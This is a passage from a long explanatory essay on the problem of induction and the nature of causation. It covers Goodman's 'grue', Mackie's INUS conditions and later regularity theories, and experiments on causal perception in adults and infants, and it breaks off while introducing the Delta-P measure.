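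To get a single figure for the next trial, Martin and colleagues choose the estimate that minimises the worst expected error their possibilities allow. For ten successes, it falls between Laplace's 0.917 and the 0.955 given by Jeffreys's prior, another standard choice. The differences are small, and the main advantage is that nobody has to invent a prior opinion to get an answer.

Martin and colleagues remove one of Laplace's two assumptions but still treat the trials as independent, with a chance that never changes. They state that their model does not permit changes from one trial to the next, and they set aside the question of how well such a model fits reality. Their 95 per cent guarantee therefore holds for bread only if future loaves resemble past ones in this respect, which is the assumption Hume wanted a reason to believe.

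### Which pattern should people project?

Even if all these difficulties were solved and people knew that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, they would still need to know in which respects. A woman who has been under 40 on every birthday so far should not expect to be under 40 on all her future birthdays, however many she has already had.

In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented word, "grue", to argue that the same observations can seem to support conflicting predictions. An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a chosen future date, say 1 January 2050, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and every one is also grue. If these emeralds are a reason to think that all emeralds are green, they seem to be an equally good reason to think that all emeralds are grue. But the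 two conclusions conflict, since a grue emerald first observed in 2051 would be blue.

Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on the language one starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the word is artificial. "Bleen" means blue if observed before 2050 and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if observed before 2050 and bleen otherwise, and would think that our word was the one with a date in its definition.

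Probability theory does not favour the green hypothesis either. Karl Popper observed that if two hypotheses both imply the evidence, the evidence does not change the ratio of their probabilities. So someone who begins by thinking the green hypothesis a thousand times as probable as the grue one, or the reverse, will still think so after a million emeralds. The possibilistic method does not help, because any hypothesis that implies the evidence remains fully possible.

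Almost everyone would say, surely rightly, that a gemstone's colour has nothing to do with when people first look at it. But this is background knowledge about what colour depends on, and counting green emeralds doesn't provide it. Repetition supports a prediction only when combined with some view about which features of the cases belong together.

### Local facts instead of a general rule

John Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks this last point is the key to the problem. In *The Problem of Induction* (2021), he argues that there are no universal rules of induction and that particular facts justify particular inductions. A chemist who measures the density of one pure sample of gold can expect the same of other samples at the same temperature, because samples of a chemical element are alike in such properties. Someone who weighs one dog learns little about the weight of other dogs. The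 two inferences have the same form, and only the facts about gold and dogs explain why one is good and the other is poor. Norton argues that if no general rule or uniformity principle supports all inductions, Hume's demand to justify one no longer applies.

The obvious objection is that the fact about chemical elements also came from induction, as did whatever supports it. Norton accepts this, but replies that the chain of support runs back and forth through a mature science, with results in one area supporting results in another, rather than climbing towards ever more general principles that nobody could support. Scientists can also adopt a hypothesis provisionally and find evidence for it later. He thinks that circles in this network do harm only if they lead to contradictions or leave the conclusions undetermined, and that scientists routinely repair both faults.

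Norton gives a convincing account of how scientists tell good inductions from bad ones, and it handles the dogs and the emeralds better than any counting rule. It is less convincing as an answer to Hume. A sceptic can grant that the whole network is coherent and fits every observation so far, then ask why it should fit future ones. The sceptic could even rewrite the entire network in the style of "grue", with every law changing in 2050, and the rewritten results would support one another just as well.

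### Weaker kinds of justification

Other philosophers accept that Hume has ruled out what he was looking for, and propose that induction needs something less.

P. F. Strawson argued in 1952 that having good reason for a general belief simply means having seen many favourable cases in varied conditions. We can ask whether a particular induction meets this standard, but asking whether induction as a whole is reasonable is like asking whether the legal system as a whole is legal, when there is no further law to appeal to. This does count against the complaint that induction is "unreasonable" in the ordinary sense of the word. But Strawson allowed that whether induction will go on succeeding is a separate, factual question, and Laurence BonJour objects that this is the question that matters. Strawson's argument would also vindicate an oracle in a society where people called a belief reasonable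 when the oracle had endorsed it.

Hans Reichenbach compared induction to an operation. A doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that nothing else could, has a good reason to operate. Reichenbach thought the aim of induction was to find the frequency a series of events settles on in the long run. His rule is to expect the frequency observed so far and correct it as new cases come in. This rule will eventually come as close to the long-run frequency as anyone likes, unless the series never settles, in which case there is no such frequency for any method to find.

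Reichenbach's argument is valid, but it applies to too many rules. One of them is "expect a frequency of one half until you have seen a billion cases, and then expect the observed frequency", which also finds the right answer eventually. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer 0.99 to 0.5 after 100 nourishing loaves, and everyone has to act long before the billionth. Reichenbach suggested that his own rule was simpler to use and carried the smallest risk. But simplicity only makes a rule convenient, and it's hard to see how he could show that the risk is smaller without assuming something about how the series will go.

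Gerhard Schurz's version of Reichenbach's idea deals with much of the short-run problem. It applies induction to methods of prediction instead of directly to events. A forecaster might consult a statistician, an astrologer and a friend with hunches, and keep a score for each. She predicts a weighted average of their predictions, and each adviser's weight depends on how far their success rate exceeds her own. Mathematicians have proved, without assuming that nature is uniform, that with a finite number of advisers her success rate will approach that of the best one in the long run, whatever events occur. They have also proved limits on how far behind she can fall in the meantime.

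Schurz then adds that the advisers who use ordinary induction have done best so far, so the person with the scorecard is justified in favouring them now. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, objects that this justification does not carry over, because the mathematical proof concerns the averaging strategy, and ordinary induction is a different strategy that happens at present to give similar predictions. If a coin toss happened to agree with careful scientific reasoning, nobody would say that tossing the coin was a justified way to make that prediction. In *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction* (2023), Schurz concedes that the premise she attacks, that any method giving approximately the same prediction as a justified method is also justified, is too strong. He maintains that his argument needs only a much weaker and very plausible condition.

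Even if Schurz is right about this, his strategy does only as well as the best available adviser, which may still predict badly. "Grue" is a problem here too. If one adviser always predicts green emeralds and another always predicts grue ones, their records will be identical until 2050, so they will have equal weight when someone digs up the first emerald of that year. The strategy will recover quickly once the stone turns out to be green, but before then it gives no reason to expect green. Schurz's result is still the most secure of these replies because it rests on a proof, but it supports only a policy for choosing among predictions and gives no reason to think that any of them is probably true.

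### Predicting a storm and causing one

If the problem of induction were solved, the barometer record could fully justify expectations about the next case. Laplace's rule also covers mixed records. After *s* successes in *n* trials, it gives the next trial a probability of success of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Storms followed 27 of the 30 falls in the needle, so the probability of a storm after the next fall is 28/32, or 0.875.

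That would not yet be a reason to think that the fall causes the storm. Hume noticed inferences of this sort in *Sceptical Doubts*. Heat and light are both effects of fire, he says, and people can justly infer one from the other even though the light doesn't cause the heat.

A solution to the problem of induction would also not tell anyone what will happen if they push the barometer needle down by hand. The uniformity principle covers cases that resemble the observed ones, and nobody pushed the needle during the 100 days of observation. Treating a push as one more fall assumes that how the needle came to fall makes no difference, which is an assumption about causes. Even someone who knew about every fall and storm that will ever happen, and so had no inductions left to make, could ask whether the falls cause the storms.

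## Could a cause be nothing more than a regular sequence?

According to the regularity theory of causation, whether barometer falls cause storms depends only on further facts about what follows what, such as whether storms follow drops in air pressure and whether they follow a push on the needle. On this view, there is no hidden connection beyond these sequences. The theory grew out of Hume's definition of cause as regular sequence, whether or not he held the theory himself.

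The simplest version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) sets it out, has three conditions. A particular event c causes a particular event e if and only if:

1. c is contiguous with e, meaning next to it in space and time;
2. c comes before e;
3. an event of the same kind as e follows every event of the same kind as c.

Contiguity can hold through a chain of events, as when a thrown rock travels several metres and then breaks a window. *Causation* illustrates the need for exceptionless succession with a scene from the film *Saving Private Ryan*, in which a captain fires his pistol at a tank just as an aircraft's bomb destroys it. The bullet hits the tank immediately before the explosion, so it satisfies contiguity and priority. But five earlier bullets from the same pistol had no effect, so the bullet did not cause the explosion.

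The regularity theory doesn't require powers or necessary connections, so it doesn't matter that Hume could not observe any. It also explains how people find causes. They see which event came first and where the events happened, and they notice what regularly follows what. But the theory covers only causes that always produce their effects, and it rules out by definition any effect that comes before its cause or at the same time.

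### Regular sequences without causation

A cock crows before sunrise, but silencing it would not delay the dawn. A regularity theorist could dismiss this example because cocks don't crow reliably, but Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume's, found a sequence without exceptions. In 1788 he objected that if Hume were right, night would be the cause of day and day the cause of night, since no two things have followed each other more constantly.

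John Stuart Mill answered in *A System of Logic* (1843) that an effect must follow its cause unconditionally, whatever else happens. Day follows night only if the sun rises. If the sun went out, the night would continue, so night does not cause day.

Mill gets the case right, but nobody has ever seen the sun go out, so his claim about what would happen if it did does not describe an observed sequence. He could support it only by appealing to wider regularities, such as a room going dark when its only lamp goes out. The theory therefore has to give some regularities more weight than others.

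Mill's reply doesn't answer Abraham's example of Tuesday and Wednesday, because Wednesday follows Tuesday whatever else happens. But it does so only because "Wednesday" means the day after Tuesday. Modern regularity theorists exclude such pairs. Baumgartner, in *A Regularity Theoretic Approach to Actual Causation*, requires the kinds of event in a causal regularity to be logically independent. Abraham could fairly say that perfect succession is then not enough for causation. But the extra requirement has nothing to do with production, so it doesn't support his view that causation includes production.

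### Causes that act only once

If a giant meteor caused the extinction of the dinosaurs, the simple regularity theory implies that dinosaurs go extinct after every giant meteor. That won't happen after the next one, because they are already extinct. It also seems odd that events far away in space and time should determine whether this meteor caused this extinction.

A defender could describe the events more narrowly, as a meteor of exactly this size striking this place. Then the regularity holds, but only because it has a single instance, and such regularities are too easy to find. *Causation* gives the example of an imaginary isotope, "unobtanium-352", that only ever has one atom. The atom decays beside Abraham Lincoln just before he gives the Gettysburg Address. A famous speech therefore follows every decay of unobtanium-352, but the decay did not cause the speech. If the defender describes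 the events more broadly, as large meteors and mass extinctions, the regularity fails, since many large meteors have struck the Earth without causing a mass extinction.

Curt Ducasse, an American philosopher, thought regularity has nothing to do with what causation is. In 1926 he proposed that the cause of a particular change is the only other change in its immediate surroundings just before it. He illustrated this by placing a parcel on a desk in front of his students. When he put his hand on it, one end began to glow, and the students said his touch had caused the glow, though they had never seen this happen before.

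The students judged from a single case, but they relied on a lot of past experience. If a door had slammed as Ducasse touched the parcel, they would probably have ignored it, because they knew that many devices respond to touch and few to slamming doors. Ducasse could reply that this concerns only how they knew the cause, but his definition has the same problem. Many things change in a room at any moment, and a single instance doesn't separate the change that mattered from the others.

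In her 1971 lecture, Elizabeth Anscombe attacked the assumption that the same cause always has the same effect. Suppose a man has one contact with someone who has a contagious disease, and then comes down with it. We conclude that he caught it from that person. But a doctor asked beforehand could have told him only that he might or might not catch it. Anscombe held that an effect is something that comes from its cause, and that whether it had to come is a separate question.

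A regularity theorist can reply that the contact was only part of the cause, and that the same contact with the same immune system in the same state would always lead to infection. Anscombe thought people had no good reason to assume this. She described a bomb wired to a Geiger counter, with radioactive material nearby that may or may not trigger it. If radioactive decay is random, no set of conditions guarantees an explosion, but if the bomb explodes, the material still caused it. This example is more damaging to the theory than the infection example, and Baumgartner and other modern defenders avoid it by limiting their accounts to deterministic causes.

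### From regularities to laws

One of Mill's two changes to the theory dealt with exceptions. A man may die from eating a dish that does other people no harm. Mill thought the real cause was the whole set of conditions that death invariably follows, such as eating the dish and having a particular bodily constitution. The set can include absences, such as the lack of an antidote.

Mill's other change was to require that the succession be a law of nature. A regularity theorist cannot, without circularity, define a law as a regularity that comes from a causal connection. The best-system account, which Mill anticipated and Frank Ramsey and David Lewis developed in the twentieth century, avoids this problem. Imagine organising all the truths about what ever happens into a system of axioms and their consequences. Adding axioms can capture more of these truths but makes the system less simple. The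 laws are the regularities that appear as axioms or theorems in every system that strikes the best balance between simplicity and information. A law of motion qualifies because it implies an enormous number of facts, whereas a generalisation about cocks and sunrises does not.

Laws also help with the meteor, because the particular pair of events need not repeat. Laws about motion, heat, dust and sunlight have countless instances and need not mention meteors or dinosaurs. Together with the details of the impact, they may imply the extinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar advantage of theories on which a cause is something from which one can infer the effect, given enough background theory.

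But the balance between simplicity and information seems to depend partly on human standards. A system that looks simple to us might look complicated to someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen". Lewis assumed that some properties are natural, meaning that they mark real similarities between things, but he treated naturalness as basic and did not define it. Some philosophers also think stable regularities need a deeper explanation than their place in a good summary.

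Even with these points settled, appealing to laws does not solve the barometer problem. Suppose low pressure always made the needle fall and then always brought a storm, and nothing else ever moved a needle. "A storm follows every fall" would be a theorem of the best system, and so a law, but the falls would still not cause the storms.

### Mackie's house fire

In 1965 the Australian philosopher John Mackie proposed what became the best-known version of the regularity theory. In his example, experts conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. They don't mean that a short circuit was necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started the fire, or that it was enough on its own, since it would have done nothing without inflammable material nearby.

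Write S for the short circuit, I for inflammable material nearby, K for a working sprinkler, O for an overturned lit stove and F for the fire. The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and ↔ means "if and only if". If these are the only ways a fire can start, then

(S ∧ I ∧ ¬K) ∨ (O ∧ I ∧ ¬K) ↔ F

The short circuit has four features here:

- It is insufficient, because S alone does not lead to a fire.
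- It is a non-redundant part of its combination, because I ∧ ¬K without S does not lead to a fire either.
- The combination S ∧ I ∧ ¬K is unnecessary, because the stove could have started a fire instead.
- The combination is sufficient, because a fire always follows it.

Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, for an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. On his theory, the short circuit caused this fire because it was at least an INUS condition for fires and the other factors in its combination were present. Mackie also relied on a background he called the causal field, which contains whatever people hold fixed when they ask for a cause. When they ask why a woman died, for example, they usually take it for granted that she was born.

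Mackie's definition lets something be a cause even if its effect does not always follow, which matches how people talk about short circuits. It also explains how investigators can infer that there was a short circuit if they find that the house burned down and that nobody overturned a stove.

### The factory hooters

Mackie found a counterexample to his own theory, adapted from one of Bertrand Russell's. The factory hooters in Manchester sound at five o'clock, and a moment later workers in London stop work and go home. The Manchester hooters don't cause the London workers to leave, but their sounding satisfies the definition of an INUS condition.

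Write T for its being five o'clock, M for the Manchester hooters sounding and L for the London workers leaving. P means that the Manchester hooters are in working order, and Q that the London factories' own signal is. X is anything else that sets off the Manchester hooters, such as a test, and Y is anything else that sends the London workers home, such as a fire alarm. Then

- Manchester: (T ∧ P) ∨ X ↔ M
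- London: (T ∧ Q) ∨ Y ↔ L

Suppose that M, ¬X and Q are all true. Since the Manchester hooters are sounding and nothing unusual has set them off, the Manchester line implies that it is five o'clock. Since it is five o'clock and London's signal works, the London line implies that the London workers leave. So M ∧ ¬X ∧ Q is sufficient for L.

No part of this combination is redundant. Without M, it might be eleven in the morning. Without ¬X, the hooters might be sounding for a test, and without Q, London's signal might be broken. The combination is not necessary, however, because a fire alarm could also send the workers home. The Manchester hooters are therefore an INUS condition for the London workers' leaving, and Mackie's theory implies that they cause it whenever the rest of the combination is present.

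The inference goes backwards from the Manchester hooters to the time and then forwards to the London workers leaving work, and Mackie's definition does not rule this out. He concluded that his theory was at best incomplete, and that a cause must also be causally prior to its effect. Roughly, this means that someone could prevent the effect by preventing the cause, whereas silencing the Manchester hooters would not stop the London workers from leaving. But "prevent" is itself a causal word. Mackie tried to replace it with the idea that a cause is already fixed at some time when its effect is not, but he doubted that this succeeded.

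Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May proposed a different repair in 2001, which Baumgartner developed. Mackie had removed redundant factors from each combination, but he had not removed redundant combinations from the list. The full list for London is

(M ∧ ¬X ∧ Q) ∨ (T ∧ Q) ∨ Y ↔ L

Four situations are enough to test it:

| Situation | M ∧ ¬X ∧ Q | T ∧ Q | Y | London workers leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
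| Five o'clock, everything works | true | true | false | yes |
| Five o'clock, Manchester's hooters are broken | false | true | false | yes |
| Eleven o'clock, fire alarm in London | false | false | true | yes |
| Eleven o'clock, test of Manchester's hooters | false | false | false | no |

We can drop the combination that includes the Manchester hooters, because T ∧ Q or Y is true whenever the London workers leave. We have to keep both T ∧ Q and Y, because only T ∧ Q accounts for the workers leaving on the day when Manchester's hooters are broken, and only Y accounts for them leaving during the fire alarm. This leaves (T ∧ Q) ∨ Y ↔ L, which gives the right causes.

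The same test rules out accidental regularities. Baumgartner imagines that Harold Bride, the junior wireless operator on the *Titanic*, lit the only Havana cigar of his life moments before the ship hit the iceberg. Then every time Bride lights a Havana cigar, a shipwreck follows. But iceberg collisions account for that shipwreck, the only one the cigar could account for, and for others too, so the cigar is redundant.

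### What the repair costs

The test works only if effects have alternative causes. If Manchester's hooters sounded at five o'clock every day and at no other time, M and T would always be true together. Then (M ∧ Q) ∨ Y would account for the London workers' leaving exactly as well as (T ∧ Q) ∨ Y, and the pattern of events would give us no reason to choose the clock over the hooters as the cause.

Baumgartner accepts this consequence. He thinks that every effect in our world has at least two alternative causes, and that in a world too simple for this there would be no definite facts about what causes what. Andreas and Günther (2024), in *A Regularity Theory of Causation*, agree that effects in our world seem to have alternative causes, but they want a theory that also covers imaginable worlds in which one event is the only cause of another. Such a world does seem imaginable, though a regularity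 theorist can answer that our intuitions about it come from living in this one.

Redundancy also depends on which factors people consider. Investigators who recorded the Manchester hooters but not the time would find no reason to remove the hooters from their list. Baumgartner therefore requires a cause to remain non-redundant no matter how many suitable factors anyone adds. So whether a short circuit caused a particular fire depends partly on fires in other houses. Many people think it should depend only on what happened in that house, but Baumgartner suggests they reconsider because his theory handles so many difficult cases.

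Later in 2024 Andreas and Günther raised a dilemma for Baumgartner's theory that also affects their own earlier one. In a hospital, for example, the lamps are lit if the mains supply is on or if someone has set the standby generator to start when the mains fails. One evening the mains is on and the generator is on standby. The rule "mains or standby" makes both look like causes of the light, although the generator never started.

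To get this right, the description must include the steps in between. Write C for the mains being on, A for the generator being on standby, D for current in the mains cable, B for the generator running and E for the light:

- C ↔ D
- A ∧ ¬C ↔ B
- D ∨ B ↔ E

The generator is not running, so nothing connects its being on standby to the light. But we can rely on this conclusion only if the description is complete, because an omitted step might change it. In a complete description, the current in the cable has only one cause, the mains supply. C ↔ D is symmetric, so it does not show whether the mains supply produces the current or the current produces the mains supply. Baumgartner's remedy would be to add another cause of the current, which is impossible if the description is already complete.

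So the theory can reduce causation to regularities or yield verdicts about particular cases like this one, but it can't always do both. Andreas and Günther responded by taking the direction of laws as given, which gives up the reduction, at least for now. They also suggest avoiding the choice by treating a simple description as an abridged version of a richer one in which every effect has alternative causes. This looks promising for the hospital, since a battery could also send current through the cable, but they don't work out the details in that paper.

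### Where the theory stands in 2026

*Causation* calls the regularity theory a minority approach, but its defenders have continued to refine it. Baumgartner and Falk, in *Boolean Difference-Making*, add the assumption that every complete pattern of events corresponds to exactly one causal structure. De Souter (2025), in *A reductive INUS theory of causation*, presents an abstract case that appears to violate that assumption.

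In household terms, imagine a steam boiler that drives a pump if a valve is open. A person can also work the pump by hand. Hot water reaches the bath if the boiler is burning, the pump is working and the tap is open, or if someone carries up a kettle. Another description fits the same facts. Hot water reaches the bath in any of these situations:

- The boiler is burning, someone is pumping by hand and the tap is open.
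- Nobody is pumping by hand, the pump is working and the tap is open.
- Someone carries up a kettle.

The two descriptions agree in every possible situation, because when nobody is pumping by hand, the pump works only if the boiler is burning. But the alternative description implies that a person's absence from the pump helps to cause the hot water, which is absurd. Baumgartner and Falk's tests for redundancy do not exclude this description. They can't dismiss the example as too simple, because its effects have plenty of alternative causes. De Souter thinks the theory can avoid the problem by adopting the stricter condition that Zhang and Zhang (2023) propose in *A New Minimality Condition for Boolean Accounts of Causal Regularities*.

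Others doubt that the refined theories are still about regularities alone. Andreas and Günther deny that their theory relies on counterfactual dependence, that is, on what would have happened without the cause. Beckers (2026) argues in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* that it is nevertheless a counterfactual theory.

David Papineau returns to the regularity tradition by a different route in *The Causal Structure of Reality* (2021) and *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (2025), and Papineau (2026) develops the theory at book length. Suppose that blood pressure H depends by law on anxiety A and weight W, so that H = A + W in suitable units, and that anxiety and weight are statistically unrelated. The equation A = H − W is then equally true, but heavier people tend to have higher blood pressure, so H and W are associated. On Papineau's theory, the causal version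 of a law is the one whose outside influences are independent of each other, so anxiety and weight cause blood pressure. The theory distinguishes causes from effects without assuming powers, but it leaves open what laws are, so someone who believes in necessary connections could also accept it.

### What a finite record can prove

Suppose that one of these repairs succeeds and causation consists of regularities. Observed sequences would then be part of causation and not merely a sign of it, but they still would not prove it, because a regularity covers every case, including those in the distant future. On the simple theory, if a billiard ball in the year 3000 struck another in exactly the conditions Hume had in mind and the second ball stayed still, the collisions Hume saw would not have caused any movement.

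No finite number of collisions can rule this out. On Laplace's assumptions, the probability that every future case will conform is zero, however many past cases have conformed. It is above zero only for someone who gave an exceptionless law some probability before seeing any evidence.

Causation is even harder to establish on Baumgartner's version, because a cause must also remain non-redundant when people consider further factors. He concedes that this may be difficult to show where knowledge is limited. A million days on which London workers left just after the Manchester hooters sounded would not show whether the hooters were redundant if nobody had recorded the time.

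## Do people perceive causes, learn them from repetition, or bring the idea with them?

Psychologists can test Hume's account of how people get the idea of a cause. If he was right, someone who watches two balls collide for the first time sees only one movement followed by another, and the second movement seems to come from the first only after they have watched many collisions. But people might see one ball make the other move even the first time, or they might be born with the idea of a cause and apply it to what they see.

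### Michotte's launching displays

In 1946 the Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte published experiments with displays in which a square, A, moves towards a stationary square, B. When A reaches B, A stops and B immediately moves off in the same direction at about the same speed. Almost all of Michotte's observers said that A made B move. Psychologists call this the launching effect. If B moves after a half-second delay, or if A stops just short of B, people see two unrelated movements.

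Other changes alter the impression without removing it. If A keeps moving after contact and stays against B, it seems to push B along, an effect Michotte called entraining. If B moves off more than about twice as fast as A, A seems only to trigger B to move under its own power.

Michotte thought that people could get the idea of a cause from such impressions "by simple abstraction", as they get the idea of shape from seeing shapes. He also held, as Saxe and Carey (2006) explain in *The perception of causality in infancy*, that the mechanism producing the impressions is innate and is the ultimate source of all causal understanding.

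His evidence was mostly verbal reports from observers, most of whom were trained and already knew the displays. *Detecting Launching*, a set of lecture notes on the developing mind, warns against relying on such reports. Viewers of a film that Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made in the 1940s describe moving geometric shapes as characters who chase and bully one another, but nobody concludes that the viewers literally see bullying. People who say that one square launched another may likewise be interpreting two movements.

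### Seeing a collision that did not happen

The squares in a launching display are patches of light that never collide, and the computer would move B at the same moment even if A were not there. Viewers who know this can still see A launch B. Kominsky and Scholl (2020) note in *Retinotopic adaptation reveals distinct categories of causal perception* that the impression arises whatever the viewer believes. This is good evidence that the impression doesn't come from reasoning, since people's reasoning would change once they learned how the display worked.

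Causal perception can also conflict with what people have learned from frequencies. In 1992 Anne Schlottmann and David Shanks showed people displays in which a change of colour, and not the collision, reliably predicted that object B would move. Participants learned this, but the collisions still looked just as causal. Kominsky, Strickland and colleagues (2017) cite this experiment in *Categories and Constraints in Causal Perception* as evidence that judging causes and perceiving them are separate.

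Nearby events can also create the impression that one object caused another to move. If one disc moves until it completely covers a second, which then moves off, people usually see the first disc pass over a stationary one. But if a clear launch happens nearby at the same moment, the pass looks like a launch too. Sommer describes this effect in *Context events bypass the influence of visual adaptation on the perception of causality*, a 2025 conference abstract, and credits it to Scholl and Nakayama (2002).

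So the impression is real, but it can be false. Someone who relied on it alone would think that the squares exert forces. It is more reliable outside the laboratory, where most things that move as soon as something touches them do so because of the contact. Its falsity in the laboratory also doesn't refute Michotte's account of where the idea of causation comes from, just as someone could get the idea of movement from films even though a cinema screen shows only still pictures.

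### Adaptation to launches

After someone stares at a waterfall, the rocks beside it seem to drift upwards. Long exposure to one feature makes whatever people look at next seem less like it. Psychologists take this effect, called adaptation, as a sign that part of the visual system responds specifically to that feature.

Rolfs, Dambacher and Cavanagh (2013), in *Visual adaptation of the perception of causality*, tested whether people adapt to seeing launches. They used ambiguous displays in which A stops when it partly overlaps B. With no overlap people see a launch, with complete overlap they see A pass over B, and with partial overlap their answers vary. After watching a long stream of clear launches, observers reported fewer launches in ambiguous displays that fell on the same part of the retina. A stream of "slips", in which A moves through B and stops on the far side before B moves,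 had no such effect.

A stricter standard for what counts as a launch cannot explain a larger change at one place on the retina. People might adopt such a standard after seeing hundreds of launches, but it would change their answers wherever the display appeared.

Kominsky and Wenig (2025), in *Causal Perception(s)*, repeated the experiment with 80 adults in four groups, using an eye-tracker to check where they were looking. Each person judged 180 ambiguous displays, watched 400 clear events, and then judged 180 more displays, each preceded by 16 more clear events. The fixation point moved between the two stages, so the same place on the screen fell on a different part of the retina. After watching launches, people gave more "pass" answers than before, and the increase was about 7 percentage points larger at the retinal location of the launches.

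The other groups watched events that lacked some feature of a launch. A struck a square touching B, B shattered, or B changed colour without moving. The extra increase was between 5 and 10 points in each group.

They then tested whether people also adapt to pushing. Two new groups, each of 20 adults, judged displays that could be seen as either a launch or a push. Those who had watched launches reported more pushes, and those who had watched pushes reported more launches. In a further experiment, watching a single object move by itself had no such effect. The visual system therefore seems to treat launching and pushing as different kinds of event.

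These effects are small, and Kominsky and Wenig had to exclude more than a quarter of their recruits, mostly because those people could not reliably tell the two kinds of event apart at such speed. Some adaptation also appeared at the other retinal location, and Arnold and colleagues (2015) dispute that the effect is tied to the retina. *Putting causality into context*, a 2025 preprint, reports that a nearby launch can still make a pass look like a launch after adaptation, so people must have more than one way of forming the causal impression.

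In *No logical thinking required*, a Humboldt University of Berlin press release, Rolfs said that the 2013 result moves abilities once attributed to deduction into "the realm of basic perception". The evidence supports this for collisions, but it doesn't show that people have a visual detector for causes in general. Watching objects shatter makes people see fewer launches in displays that could be a launch or a pass, but watching pushes does not. *Visual routines for detecting causal interactions are tuned to motion direction* (Ohl and Rolfs, 2025) found that adaptation to launches in one direction does not affect how people see launches more than about 30 degrees away from it. The visual system detects a handful of movement patterns that usually go with certain causes.

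Hume wrote that people who watch one collision see only that one movement follows another, and these experiments suggest that adults see more. But nobody in the experiments could tell what B would do by looking at A alone, so the results don't refute his argument that people can't deduce an effect from its cause. Adults have also watched objects collide all their lives, so their visual systems might have learned from repetition to detect launches.

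### Infants and reversed launches

Babies have had far less time to learn. In 1987 Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble tested six-month-olds with a film in which a red brick hit a green brick, which immediately moved off. They replayed the film until each infant lost interest, then ran it backwards, so that the green brick hit the red one. A second group saw the same films with a half-second pause between the two movements.

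Running a film backwards reverses the direction and order of the movements. In the film without the pause, it also reverses which brick launches which. Baillargeon explains in *Infants' understanding of the physical world* that if infants notice only movements, both groups should regain interest equally, but if they distinguish the brick that launches from the brick it launches, the first group should regain more. Leslie and Keeble found that the first group looked longer. Each group had about 17 infants, and the difference was moderately large, at about 0.7 standard deviations.

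An experiment in *Infants' representations of michottean triggering events* (Kominsky and Carey, 2024) counts against the sceptical explanation that a reversal is easier to notice when no pause separates two movements, whether or not infants see one cause the other. Kominsky and Carey repeated Leslie and Keeble's procedure with 60 infants aged six to eight months, but made B move three times as fast as A, which adults see as triggering. One group saw the movements run together, and the other saw a pause between them. When Kominsky and Carey reversed the films, infants looked for an average of 11.4 seconds without the pause and 10.5 seconds with it, a difference well within chance. So the lack of a pause is not enough to make a reversal interesting.

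Infants also notice which movements a collision can produce. If A hits a stationary B and no energy is lost, B's speed afterwards is

2 × (mass of A) × (speed of A) / (mass of A + mass of B)

If the masses are equal, B moves off at A's original speed. If A is ten times as heavy, B moves off at 1.8 times that speed, and however heavy A is, B never reaches twice A's speed. But A can be any number of times faster than B. Infants aged seven to nine months who had grown used to a launch at equal speeds looked longer when B was three times as fast as A than when A was three times as fast as B. With a pause at contact, they looked equally long at both.

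A collision also can't send B off at a right angle to A's path. In another of Kominsky and Carey's experiments, infants who had grown used to ordinary launches looked for an average of 16 seconds when B did this and 9 seconds when the whole launch was rotated by a right angle. Infants who had grown used to displays with a pause showed no reliable difference. Each of the four conditions had only 16 infants, and the contrast between launches and pauses falls just short of statistical significance if one more extreme case is left out.

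Infants also draw conclusions about things they haven't seen. If one object goes behind a screen and another then moves out from the far side, infants of seven or eight months expect the two to have touched, but not if the objects are people, who can move by themselves. Experiments including those in *Infants' Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions* (Kominsky, Li and Carey, 2022) found that ten-month-olds are surprised when a furry object that moved by itself turns out to be hollow, but not if a hand carried it. These results are stronger evidence of causal understanding than the reversed films, because the infants use one event to explain another.

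Some of the evidence is mixed. In 2001 Bélanger and Desrochers found the reversal effect when they compared launches with displays that had a gap, but not with displays that had a pause, perhaps because they tested only eight infants in each group. Kominsky and Carey did not clearly reproduce it with launches in which A moved three times as fast as B. Researchers also disagree about whether infants look longer because they are surprised or because they prefer certain sights (Dunn and Bremner, 2016).

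### Born with it, or quick to learn?

Infants can learn a good deal in six months, but Kominsky and Carey doubt that they see enough collisions in that time to learn the pattern. They mention a study suggesting that infants see many objects pushed or carried but very few struck like billiard balls, and say that recordings from cameras worn by infants could test this properly. In 2013 researchers reported that newborns prefer to look at launches rather than at displays with a pause at contact. But when the second object moved off at a right angle, newborns preferred the display with the pause, and it is hard to say what either preference means.

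Baillargeon thinks infants are born with a mechanism for learning about objects rather than with the knowledge itself. By two and a half months, they expect a toy to move if something hits it and to stay still otherwise. At about six months, they begin to expect that a larger object will knock it farther. At about eight months, they expect objects that are taller than they are wide to stay put when hit. Baillargeon suggests that infants learn this partly mistaken rule when they start to pull themselves up on table legs and the bars of cots. To learn each new rule, they need both cases in which an outcome occurs and cases in which it does not.

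The infant evidence is also hard to reconcile with Michotte's claim that all causal understanding comes from launching and similar impressions. Six-month-olds notice when the roles in a launch are reversed, but not when the roles in a push are. Ten-month-olds use a push, but not a launch, to work out whether an object can move itself. Kominsky and Carey conclude that infants begin with several separate ways of understanding particular events and no single concept of cause. If so, something else must lead people to count launching, pushing, poisoning and melting as examples of the same relation.

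Muentener and Carey (2010) go further and write that "causes cannot be seen" and that the mind must supply the idea. That is true of most causes that matter to people, such as a pill lowering a patient's blood pressure.

### Learning from frequencies

To find out whether a pill works, people compare how often patients recover with and without it. The simplest measure of this comparison is the contrast ΔP, pronounced "delta P":

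ΔP = P(effect | factor) − P(effect | no factor)

For the barometer, ΔP = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. ΔP is positive when the effect is more common with the factor than without it, zero when it is equally common either way, and negative when it is less common with the factor.

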